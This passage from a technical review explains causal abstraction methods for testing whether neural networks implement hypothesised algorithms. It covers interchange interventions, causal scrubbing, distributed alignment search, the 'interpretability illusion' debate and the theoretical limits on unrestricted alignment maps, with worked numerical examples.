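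Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrite a trained transformer as a program in RASP, a family of programming languages for describing transformer computations. They then use interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient for the task. This method often produced simple programs for small transformers that could handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. *Weights to Code* (2026) proposes a new kind of transformer whose algorithm is easier to extract, but this would not help with existing models.

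Language models can also propose hypotheses. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use agents to suggest and test competing explanations of single features rather than whole algorithms. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) applies agents to circuits and warns that the agents may simply recall the published answer for well-known ones. Its results also suggest that proposing hypotheses may not be the main bottleneck, because reliable explanations depend on designing good tests and running the code correctly.

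A researcher may also be able to specify less than the full algorithm. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange intervention accuracy uses only the high-level algorithm's answers under intervention, not its steps. The paper therefore replaces the algorithm with a list of the answers a variable can produce and a rule for which answer each intervention should give.

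## Testing whether the network implements the algorithm

Many algorithms can solve the same task, so to test whether a network implements a particular one, a researcher changes values inside both the network and a high-level model of the algorithm and compares the results. To do this, she needs to know which changes in the network correspond to which changes in the model. The theory behind this comparison came from research on when two causal models describe the same system at different levels of detail.

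### When a simple model summarizes a detailed one

A physicist can describe a litre of gas by the motions of about 10²² molecules, or by its temperature and pressure. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) count both descriptions as causal models of the same gas only if they agree about the effects of interventions, such as heating the gas. Total cholesterol, discussed earlier, fails this requirement.

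Their definition of an *exact transformation* uses two maps. The first, τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the simple one. The second, ω, turns each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the simple one. The transformation is exact if, for every allowed intervention i,

τ(P_detailed under do(i)) = P_simple under do(ω(i))

where P is the probability distribution over the model's states. ω must reach every intervention that the simple model allows. It must also preserve order, so that if one intervention extends another, as removing two light bulbs extends removing one, the same holds for their counterparts.

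Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this definition accepts too much. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, while the two variables are causally unrelated in the second. Suppose the only allowed intervention in the first model is to set X₁, and the only one in the second is to set both variables to the same value. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, although only the first contains a causal link. If no interventions are allowed and the background conditions never vary, any two models satisfy the definition.

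Beckers and Halpern therefore add requirements in stages:

- *Uniform transformation*: the match must hold for every probability distribution over the background conditions.
- *Abstraction*: τ determines ω, so nobody can pair up interventions to suit the result. Every state of the simple model must also correspond to some state of the detailed one.
- *Strong abstraction*: every possible intervention on the simple model must have a counterpart in the detailed one.
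- *Constructive abstraction*: each variable of the simple model must also summarize its own separate group of detailed variables.

One example of grouping has 99 voters in three blocs of 33 and a simple model that records only each bloc's total. Setting all 33 votes in a bloc fixes its total, but setting only one vote has no counterpart in the simple model because the total still depends on the other 32. The same is true in a network when four neurons together stand for one variable and a researcher overwrites only one of them.

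Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful of these notions in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as particularly useful for AI models.

### Constructive abstraction in a network

Suppose the task is to add three numbers, and the hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y:

- S = x + y
- O = S + z

Suppose also that the network computes:

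- a = 2x + 2y
- b = z
- out = a/2 + b

The researcher matches a with S and out with O. She translates a into S by halving it, and leaves b unmatched. The high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of the network L if

τ(L under i) = H under ω(i)

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in H. In words, intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. For example, let the input be (1, 2, 3) and set a to 18:

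- *Intervene, then simplify.* The network computes b = 3 and out = 12. Translating this state gives S = 9 and O = 12.
- *Simplify, then intervene.* Setting a to 18 translates into setting S to 9. The high-level model then computes O = 9 + 3 = 12.

Geiger and colleagues show that any such simplification combines three steps: ignoring some variables, merging variables into groups, and merging values that make no difference. The third step is easy to get wrong. One of their examples is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers:

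- y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- output = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

Geiger and colleagues ignore y₃, merge y₁ with y₂, and reduce the pair to a single value that is yes if x₁ is at least as large as x₂ and no otherwise. The simplified model outputs x₁ if the value is yes and x₂ if it is no. It is correct on every input, and they present it as a constructive abstraction.

The simplified model does not satisfy their definition, however. If we run the network on (5, 3) but set y₁ and y₂ to 8 and 0, their values on (9, 1), it outputs ½(8 + 0 + 8) = 8. The simplified model still outputs 5, because its yes-or-no value is "yes" for both inputs. The last step of the simplification discarded the size of the difference, which the network uses. A model that keeps both numbers outputs 8, as the network does.

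In the version published in 2025, Geiger and colleagues extend the theory because networks often spread a concept over neurons that also carry other concepts. An ordinary intervention replaces a neuron's whole value, which disturbs every concept the neuron carries. The extended theory also allows interventions that change part of a value and keep the rest. For instance, setting the tens digit of 347 to 8 gives 387. Setting two different digits gives the same result in either order, and setting the same digit twice leaves only the second value. Geiger and colleagues prove that a family of interventions with these two properties behaves like ordinary interventions on a new set of variables, here the digits. Directions in a network's activation space can serve as variables in the same way, and researchers usually have to learn which directions to use.

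### The interchange intervention

The theory does not tell a researcher which value of S an arbitrary activation stands for. The 2021 paper by Geiger, Lu and colleagues avoids this problem by using only activations that the network produces on real inputs. If the input is (4, 5, 6), then whatever the chosen location contains must stand for S = 9, provided the hypothesis is correct. This gives a procedure:

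1. Choose the location in the network that is supposed to hold S.
2. Choose a *base* input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a *source* input, such as (4, 5, 6).
3. Run the high-level model on the source and record S = 9.
4. Run it on the base with S set to 9. Its output changes from 6 to 12, which is the prediction.
5. Run the network on the source and save the activation at the chosen location.
6. Run the network on the base, overwrite that location with the saved activation, and check whether the output is 12.
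7. Repeat with many pairs of inputs. If the model has several intermediate variables, also replace more than one at a time, using different sources.

Steps 5 and 6 are activation patching, and Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patching" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. The high-level model adds an exact prediction for each patched run.

One correct prediction is weak evidence, even when the predicted change in the output is large. The table shows what a network would output if the location held something else and the rest of the network supplied the missing numbers from the base input.

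| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

The source (4, 5, 9) can distinguish x + y from y + z, but (4, 5, 6) cannot, because each of its numbers is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base.

Neither source would reveal that a location holds x and y in separate neurons. If the network adds all three numbers in a single step, a researcher can group the neurons for x and y and define S as their sum. The high-level model is then a constructive abstraction, even though the network never computes x + y separately. Passing the test therefore means that x and y affect the output only through their sum, not that the network computes this sum before using z.

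### What a score of 80% means

Trained networks rarely match a high-level model on every swap, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions on which the two outputs agree:

accuracy = E_i [ 1 if out(L under i) = out(H under ω(i)), otherwise 0 ]

E_i is the average over the chosen interventions. If the base and source are always the same input, this measures only whether the network and the high-level model normally give the same answers.

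The score is one way to measure *approximate abstraction*. A researcher has to choose how to compare two states, which interventions to try, and how to summarize the results. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), by Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern, uses the largest error instead of an average. The two can differ widely, as in an example from Geiger and colleagues where a detailed model adds whole numbers and a simple one first rounds each number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 + 18, the detailed model gives 35, which rounds down to 30, but the simple model gives 10 + 10 = 20. If all final digits are equally common, the results differ by 10 for 45% of pairs and agree for the rest, so the average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10. The largest error matters to an engineer who needs a guarantee for every input.

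A score of 80% means that the high-level model correctly predicted the result of four out of five sampled swaps. How impressive this is depends on what a location with no effect on the output would score. In the addition task with numbers from 1 to 10, two random inputs have the same x + y about 7% of the time. The high-level model predicts an unchanged output only in those cases, so a location with no effect would score about 7%.

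The baseline is much higher in a task that Geiger and colleagues use as their main illustration. The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, square or pentagon. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. If all inputs are equally common, the check on the first pair gives the same result for the base and the source in five cases out of nine. A location with no effect would therefore score 56% in a network that solves the task perfectly. A location that scores 80% might succeed on all the swaps that should change nothing and on only 55% of those that should change the answer. Researchers can reveal this by separately scoring the swaps that should change the answer.

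The average also doesn't show where the failures are, which is why Pîslar and colleagues combined models. A score of 100% covers only the swaps researchers tried. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for the shapes task and checked every interchange intervention, including all 531,441 that replace both intermediate results from separate sources, but nobody can check every possible prompt in a language model.

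### Ablation, mediation and circuits as small abstractions

Geiger and colleagues argue that most methods for intervening on networks are special cases of causal abstraction in which the high-level model has only two or three variables.

| Method | High-level model | What a perfect match means |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour alone | Input → output | The model predicts the network's answers |
| Mediation analysis | Input → component → output | The whole effect passes through the component |
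| Ablation | Input and an on/off switch → output | Removing the component causes the predicted damage |
| Circuit testing | Input and an on/off switch → output | The behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is cut |

In this framework, ablation is limited because its high-level model has a variable for whether the researcher removed a component, but none for what the component represents. An interchange intervention on S gives more information because S has many possible values, each with its own predicted output.

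The common language also makes it easier to compare scores. The logit difference, the KL divergence and interchange intervention accuracy compare outputs differently, and any of them can be averaged over the same interventions. But nearly any experiment fits the framework once someone has chosen how to compare outputs and which interventions to average over, so calling a result an approximate abstraction is not very informative until the researcher specifies those choices.

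Mediation analysis fits less neatly than the table suggests. If a component is the only route from input to output, its indirect effect equals the total effect, but a component can have an indirect effect equal to the total effect without being the only route. In the AND gate described earlier, noising either input removes the whole effect, although neither input carries it alone. A component with a partial effect, like most attention heads in the IOI circuit, does not perfectly match the three-variable chain. For these components, the older decomposition into direct and indirect effects is more informative.

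The unification has not settled the terminology either. Geiger and colleagues use "indirect effect" to mean the total indirect effect, and their direct effect also includes the interaction. For the patient who took a drug and aspirin, these effects would be 4 and 3. They add up to 7 rather than the total effect of 5 because both include the interaction.

### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a different test, called causal scrubbing, in 2022. It also starts with a high-level model, but it replaces activations in ways that *should not* change the output if the hypothesis is right.

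In the addition task, suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the hypothesis assigns one location to x + y and another to z. The first location receives its activation from a random input with x + y = 3, such as (2, 1, 9), and the second from a random input with z = 3, such as (7, 4, 3). Any connection that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant carries a value from an unrelated input. The algorithm applies these rules backwards through the network, so one test can combine activations from many inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6. Chan and colleagues score a hypothesis by how much of its performance the network retains.

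Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, found that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects.

Causal scrubbing can accept a high-level model that gives wrong answers. Suppose the model outputs −(x + y + z). Scrubbing uses the model only to decide which inputs agree on a variable, and reversing the sign does not change which inputs agree, so the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention rejects it because the model predicts −12 and the network outputs 12.

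Scrubbing can pass a hypothesis that attributes too much information to a location. Suppose the first location holds only x + y, but under the hypothesis it holds x, y and z, and the output uses the average of this z and the one in the second location. Scrubbing replaces the first activation only with one from an input that has the same three numbers, so nothing changes and the hypothesis passes. An interchange intervention reveals the error. If we put the first activation from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the hypothesis predicts 4 + 5 + (6 + 3)/2 = 13.5, but the network gives 12.

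Scrubbing can detect a route missing from the hypothesis when interchange interventions don't. In the network with a and b, the high-level model matched a with S and left b unmatched. Interchange interventions on S don't change b, and every prediction is correct. Scrubbing replaces b with its value from a random input, which ruins the output, so the hypothesis fails the test as incomplete.

Scrubbing is therefore the stricter test of a claim that nothing else in the network matters, while interchange interventions are better for testing what a particular variable does. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) applied scrubbing to artificial causal graphs with known structure. Scrubbing reliably recognized true hypotheses and could measure how wrong a false one was, though the paper also reports limitations. Because the score is an average, better and worse answers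 can also cancel out, as in path patching.

### How many interventions are enough

All these scores are averages over a sample, and another sample would give a different number. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes treating the score as an estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to measure. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then draws n tests at random from this population and reports an interval around the average.

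For a score between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that contains the true value at least 95% of the time. It extends

√( log(2/0.05) / 2n )

to either side of the average. This is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. If she keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, she is more likely to stop at a misleading moment. Asiaee therefore also uses *confidence sequences*, which are wider intervals that remain valid however often she looks. For a score of 80%, the formulas give:

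| Number of swaps | Margin if fixed in advance | Margin if she may stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±25.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.4 points |

The formula also requires the swaps to be independent. In the 2020 study of negation, about 7 million swaps came from only 2,678 sentence pairs, so using n = 7,000,000 would greatly exaggerate the precision.

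Hoeffding's formula assumes that the results vary as much as possible. Asiaee also tries "betting" intervals, which narrow faster when the results are consistent, and finds that they require 10 to 30 times fewer tests. In simulations, 93% to 100% of these intervals contained the true value, depending on the settings. Asiaee describes this as always meeting the intended level, but 93% would fall short of the 95% used in the main experiments.

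A researcher can also concentrate on the kinds of swap that seem likely to fail, if she reweights the results to correct for it. If a kind of swap makes up 10% of the population but 40% of her tests, she gives each of those results a quarter of its usual weight. This helped to find failures, but it did not always reduce the number of tests needed. For one compressed network with a high score, the number rose from 64 to 131.

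In Asiaee's first experiment, the choice of interventions affected the measured agreement between a small network and its simplified versions far more than sampling error did. The network recognized handwritten digits, and the simplified versions kept 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. Each test swapped a random selection of the remaining neurons between two images. The best simplified version agreed with the full network 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

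Asiaee also tested IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small by restoring their clean activations in the counterfactual run. On average, the circuits recovered 95.9% to 97.2% of the logit difference. With betting intervals, about 100 tests were enough to establish recovery of at least 90%. But these scores are capped at 100%, so they would not reveal the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found in the same task. Asiaee acknowledges that the intervals address only estimation. They cannot show that the score measures the right thing or that the high-level model captures the network's causal structure.

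The intervals also need correcting when a researcher tries many locations and reports the best one, because the highest score is often partly due to luck. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of locations. For the 36 locations in the study of negation, this would widen a margin of 4.3 points, based on 1,000 swaps, to 6.0 points. The researcher could instead choose the location using one set of inputs and measure its score on another.

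## Learning where a variable is represented

Researchers have matched high-level variables with heads, layers or groups of neurons, but a trained network need not store a variable in one of these components. Vision researchers face a similar problem, because no single pixel in an image is a meaningful cause of what a viewer does. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) shows how to construct the causal variable from the pixels.

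### Grouping images by their effects

In the main example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. Two hidden coin flips determine which bars appear. The horizontal bar makes a behaviour more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour, but the coin that produces it affects the behaviour directly. With made-up numbers, the probability of the behaviour is 0.1, plus 0.6 if there is a horizontal bar, plus 0.2 if the vertical bar's coin lands heads.

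| Bars in the image | Probability when we observe the image | Probability when we choose the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Vertical only | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Horizontal only | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If we see a vertical bar, we can infer that the coin landed heads, but when we draw the bar ourselves, the coin still lands heads only half the time.

Chalupka and colleagues define two ways of grouping images by their relation to a behaviour T. Images i and j belong to the same *observational* class if P(T | i) = P(T | j), and to the same *causal* class if P(T | man(i)) = P(T | man(j)), where man(i) means that an experimenter sets the image to i. This example has four observational classes and two causal classes. The "visual cause" is the variable whose value is the image's causal class, which here depends on whether the image contains a horizontal bar.

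Their *causal coarsening theorem* shows that, for almost all probability distributions that produce a given set of observational classes, causal classes can merge observational classes but never split them. A researcher can therefore group images using observational data, test one image from each group, and merge the groups that have the same effect. In the example, she needs to test only four images, however many there are in total.

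The exceptions require exact coincidences. Suppose the horizontal bar and the coin each add 0.4. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar then both have an observed probability of 0.5, so they fall into one group. In an experiment, their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, so labeling the whole group from a test of one image would mislabel the images of the other kind. Chalupka and colleagues note that their proof is closely connected to the causal faithfulness assumption, which also rules out exact coincidences. With limited data, a near coincidence could cause the same mistake.

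They also trained a neural network to predict an image's causal class and used it to alter images as little as possible while changing the behaviour. They tested the altered images, added the results to the training data and repeated the process. On simulated images with bars, the failure rate fell from about 40% to 6% in 20 rounds.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups effects as well as causes, and *Unsupervised Discovery of El Nino Using Causal Feature Learning* (2016) applies the method to climate data. Both acknowledge that useful groups may not exist, since every small difference could matter. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) uses the same two groupings and assumes a finite number of groups.

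### From neurons to directions

In a network, the activations correspond to the images and the output to the behaviour. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers look for a *direction* (a weighted combination of neurons) or a *subspace* made up of several directions. A direction can predict a concept even if later layers don't use it, just as the vertical bar predicted the behaviour without causing it.

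The best-known method for finding such directions is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They cite a 2017 overview of causal feature learning among the theories of causal abstraction, and they also cite *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, which Eberhardt co-wrote after his work with Chalupka. But they credit the idea of distributed variables to connectionist work from 1986, particularly Paul Smolensky's, and the search itself does not seem to come from causal feature learning. Causal feature learning constructs a variable from its effects, whereas DAS looks for a variable that the researcher has already defined.

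### Distributed alignment search

The procedure is:

1. Write a high-level model and choose a variable in it.
2. Choose a location in the network and the number of dimensions, k, that the variable may occupy.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the activations b and s at that location.
4. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R, which describes the same activations with new coordinates.
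5. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the source. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
6. Make the corresponding swap in the high-level model to get the predicted answer.
7. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the network's answer closer to the prediction. Keep the network and the high-level model fixed.
8. Repeat with many pairs, then test the final R on new ones.

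If m is a list with 1 for each swapped coordinate and 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, the new activation is

R⁻¹ [ m ∘ Rs + (1 − m) ∘ Rb ]

Training looks for the R that minimizes

Σ CE( network's output after the swap, high-level model's output after the swap )

over pairs of inputs. CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the predicted answer. When k is 1, the swap changes the activation along a single direction v of length 1, and the new activation is b + (v·s − v·b)v.

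Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two neurons and computes whether both its inputs are 1:

- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, which counts as "true" if positive

Suppose the high-level variable is the first input. If the base is (0, 1) and the source's first input is 1, the swap should make the answer "true". The table shows the output for two sources and three directions, with each direction given as its angle from the first neuron's axis.

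| Direction | Output with source (1, 1) | Output with source (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0°, the first neuron | −0.26 | 0.08 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 45°, both neurons equally | 0.08 | −0.52 |

Only the 20° direction, v = (0.94, 0.34), gives the right answer for both sources. The base activation is b = (−0.34, 0.94), so v·b = 0. For the source (1, 1), v·s = 1, so the swap adds v to the base activation. The result is (0.60, 1.28), which is the activation the network computes on the input (1, 1). A researcher who tested only single neurons would wrongly conclude that the network has no separate variable for the first input. The table also shows that training needs varied pairs, because the source (1, 1) alone could not rule out 45°.

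### The first results

Geiger and colleagues first trained a small network on an equality task like the earlier one with two pairs of shapes, and used the same high-level model, which checks each pair separately. In the network's first layer, DAS reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy (the share of swaps with the predicted result). A search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached at most 60%, and matching each variable to the neurons closest to the learned subspace reached 73%. However, these scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation.

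They then returned to the negation task from 2020, using a version of BERT trained to solve it perfectly. In layer 9, DAS found one subspace for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second, again with 100% accuracy. The closest groups of neurons scored 51%. The paper's nine scores for the search over neighbouring neurons are all identical to those for the equality task, which looks like a copying error.

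A further test changed the interpretation of the entailment result by suggesting that the subspace stores the two words rather than the relation between them. Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation to split the subspace into two parts, one for each word, and reached up to 98% accuracy. The same test on the equality network reached about 51%, close to chance, so that network seems to represent whether two objects are equal without also storing what they are.

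Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. They conclude that DAS cannot create entirely new behaviours from random structure. Still, a score above chance in a very wide network is weak evidence of a learned algorithm.

### Comparing prices in Alpaca

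DAS requires a separate search for each possible k, which is slow when an activation has thousands of dimensions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate, numbered i, gets a weight of

sigmoid((i − l)/β) · sigmoid((u − i)/β)

where l and u are learned boundaries and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight determines how much of the coordinate comes from the source. As β shrinks during training, the weights approach 1 between the boundaries and 0 outside them.

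Wu and colleagues used this method on Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion parameters and extra training to follow instructions. They told it to say yes only if a price was between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They compared four high-level models, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| What the intermediate variables represent | Highest accuracy | Approximate accuracy with a random rotation |
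|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | 60% |
| The pair of limits | 72% | 60% |

The first two models fit much better than the others. They do not conflict, because the first simply leaves the check on the upper limit unanalysed. Each variable needed only 5–10% of the dimensions. These scores are somewhat flattering, since each is the highest over many layers and tokens, and the researchers kept the best of three training runs. The controls make it hard to attribute the result to selection alone:

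- At one of the best locations, replacing the learned rotation with a random one lowered the accuracy of the two-limit model from 83% to 53%.
- A rotation trained with the limits $5.49 and $8.49 scored 94%, and it scored 95% with the limits $2.51 and $5.51.
- The two-limit model still reached 83% after the researchers put irrelevant text before the instructions. It also reached 83% when they changed the answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False".
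- In a copy of the model with random weights, Boundless DAS reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer. This fell to 0% in the transfer tests.

In the last control, Wu and colleagues could find subspaces that shifted the output towards "dog" and "give" even in a random model. Transfer matters because some directions control the output by chance. The experiment is good evidence that Alpaca's checks on the limits carry over to new prompts, but it can only rank the four hypotheses the researchers thought of.

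More recent studies use DAS on a wider range of questions. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to look for variables that hold numbers, and tests the learned rotation on new swaps. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) first fits a simpler model to a language model's answers, then uses DAS to test for the simpler model's variables in the language model. The swaps indicate that differences in numbers and in units both affect the language model's decisions. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how models choose the right pronoun for a person.

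Two studies of syntax, *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), swap activations between minimally different sentences. The multilingual study uses a single direction for each variable. It leaves German and Dutch out of one comparison because their embedded verbs come at the end of the clause, so positions do not match those in the other languages. Both studies measure success by the change in odds rather than the share of answers that change.

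### Waking a dormant pathway

A learned direction can change the output as predicted even if the network does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, using a network that copies its input x:

- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output does not depend on h₁, so they call that direction *disconnected*. They call h₂ *dormant*, because it would affect the output but never varies. Only h₃ carries the signal. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch from a run on x = 5, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally:

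1. The activations are (1, 0, 1) in the base run and (5, 0, 5) in the source run.
2. Along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the two differ by 4/√2, entirely because of h₁.
3. Adding this difference times v changes the base activation by (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if we had patched h₃.

The disconnected direction supplies the information about the source, and the dormant one supplies the effect. Neither could change the output alone.

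Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common in MLPs. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. They looked for an example in the IOI task by using DAS to learn a direction for the order of the two names. They did this in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found important, and in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that they considered disconnected. In the residual stream, this was the part that has no effect on the three name movers' queries.

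| What they patched | Average reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

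A 100% reduction removes the preference for the right name, and a larger reduction reverses it. Patching the direction in the MLP had a substantial effect, most of which depended on the disconnected part, even though patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The researchers tested on new names and sentence templates, so the effect was not merely a result of overfitting to the training prompts. They found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

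In the residual stream, the effect mostly survived. The residual-stream direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for two typical random directions. Makelov and colleagues therefore do not reject DAS. They consider the residual stream a safer place to use it because information from earlier components at the same token cannot bypass it.

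They found the same illusion in factual recall. Patching one direction in an MLP could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part. This may explain why other researchers had found that ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing one of the model's weight matrices, works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME's edits closely resemble interventions along a single direction, and that these interventions also stop working without their disconnected part.

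### The reply and the remaining dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly along disconnected directions, so a good variable can have a disconnected part. Their example is h₃, which Makelov and colleagues had called the true carrier of the signal in the copying network. Wu and colleagues split it into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remainder raises the output from 1 only to 1.8, not to 5, so the test would reject h₃ too.

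This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The combination of h₁ and h₂ then passes as well, because the output depends on only one direction and the remainder always points along it. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the coordinates can swap their roles.

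Wu and colleagues also criticize the experiments because the logit difference can fall by about half without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. They consider a change in 4.2% of answers to be a failure to find the variable at all. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a task and that three components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

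Wu and colleagues' reply is more persuasive on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction that makes the model give the source's answer for one pair may not represent anything general, so Wu and colleagues would require training on many pairs and testing on others. This objection does not apply to the IOI result.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, they also found about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Most of the information about name order entered through layer 8's attention heads. DAS could not change any answers using a single head. Leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10, both S-inhibition heads in the published circuit, lowered accuracy most, but using only those two heads gave less than 20%.

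The two groups therefore agree on the main measurements but disagree about what a direction like the one in the MLP means. Wu and colleagues think that such a direction, if well supported, would reveal hidden causal structure. A component could contain two subspaces that both carry a variable and normally cancel, and patching only one of them would expose its effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it unlikely to be true of so many MLPs. The random-weights result supports their view, because training cannot have produced structure in weights it never set. On either view, a successful patch shows that the direction can control the answer, but in the IOI case, patching the whole MLP shows that the MLP's ordinary activations do not control it.

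## Limiting the alignment so that the claim can fail

Distributed alignment search can only rotate a network's activations before it swaps part of them. But the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function as the alignment map, which matches parts of the activations to high-level variables. Philosophers had already found overly free mappings to be a problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

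### Whether a rock computes

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed that a system runs a program if we can match its states with the program's states so that each step of one corresponds to a step of the other. Putnam argued in 1988 that this kind of standard is too weak, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. In a simplified version, a program passes through the states A, B and A, while a rock warming in the sun passes through 10, 11 and 12 °C. If we match 10 and 12 with A and 11 with B, the rock counts as running the program, and we could match its temperatures with the states of any other three-step program in the same way.

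The matching covers only what actually happened. A program also determines what would have happened from a different state, and the rock's temperature doesn't follow anything like the program's rules. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system must have a separate part for each component of the program's state, and that these parts must affect one another as the program requires. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose causal abstraction as a precise version of this requirement. It seems well suited because an interchange intervention tests what happens when one part takes a different value.

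Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the requirement is still too weak if the alignment map is unrestricted. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. The theorem covers interchange interventions, including recursive ones. The assumptions are:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
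- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The second assumption can fail, since a ReLU can map different inputs to zero. But Sutter and colleagues prove that it almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. They also tested 1.28 million inputs on a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activations.

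### How the map supplies the answer

A made-up network shows how the proof works. It adds three digits from 1 to 9, and one of its layers has two neurons:

- h₁ = x + y + z
- h₂ = 100x + 10y + z
- output = h₁

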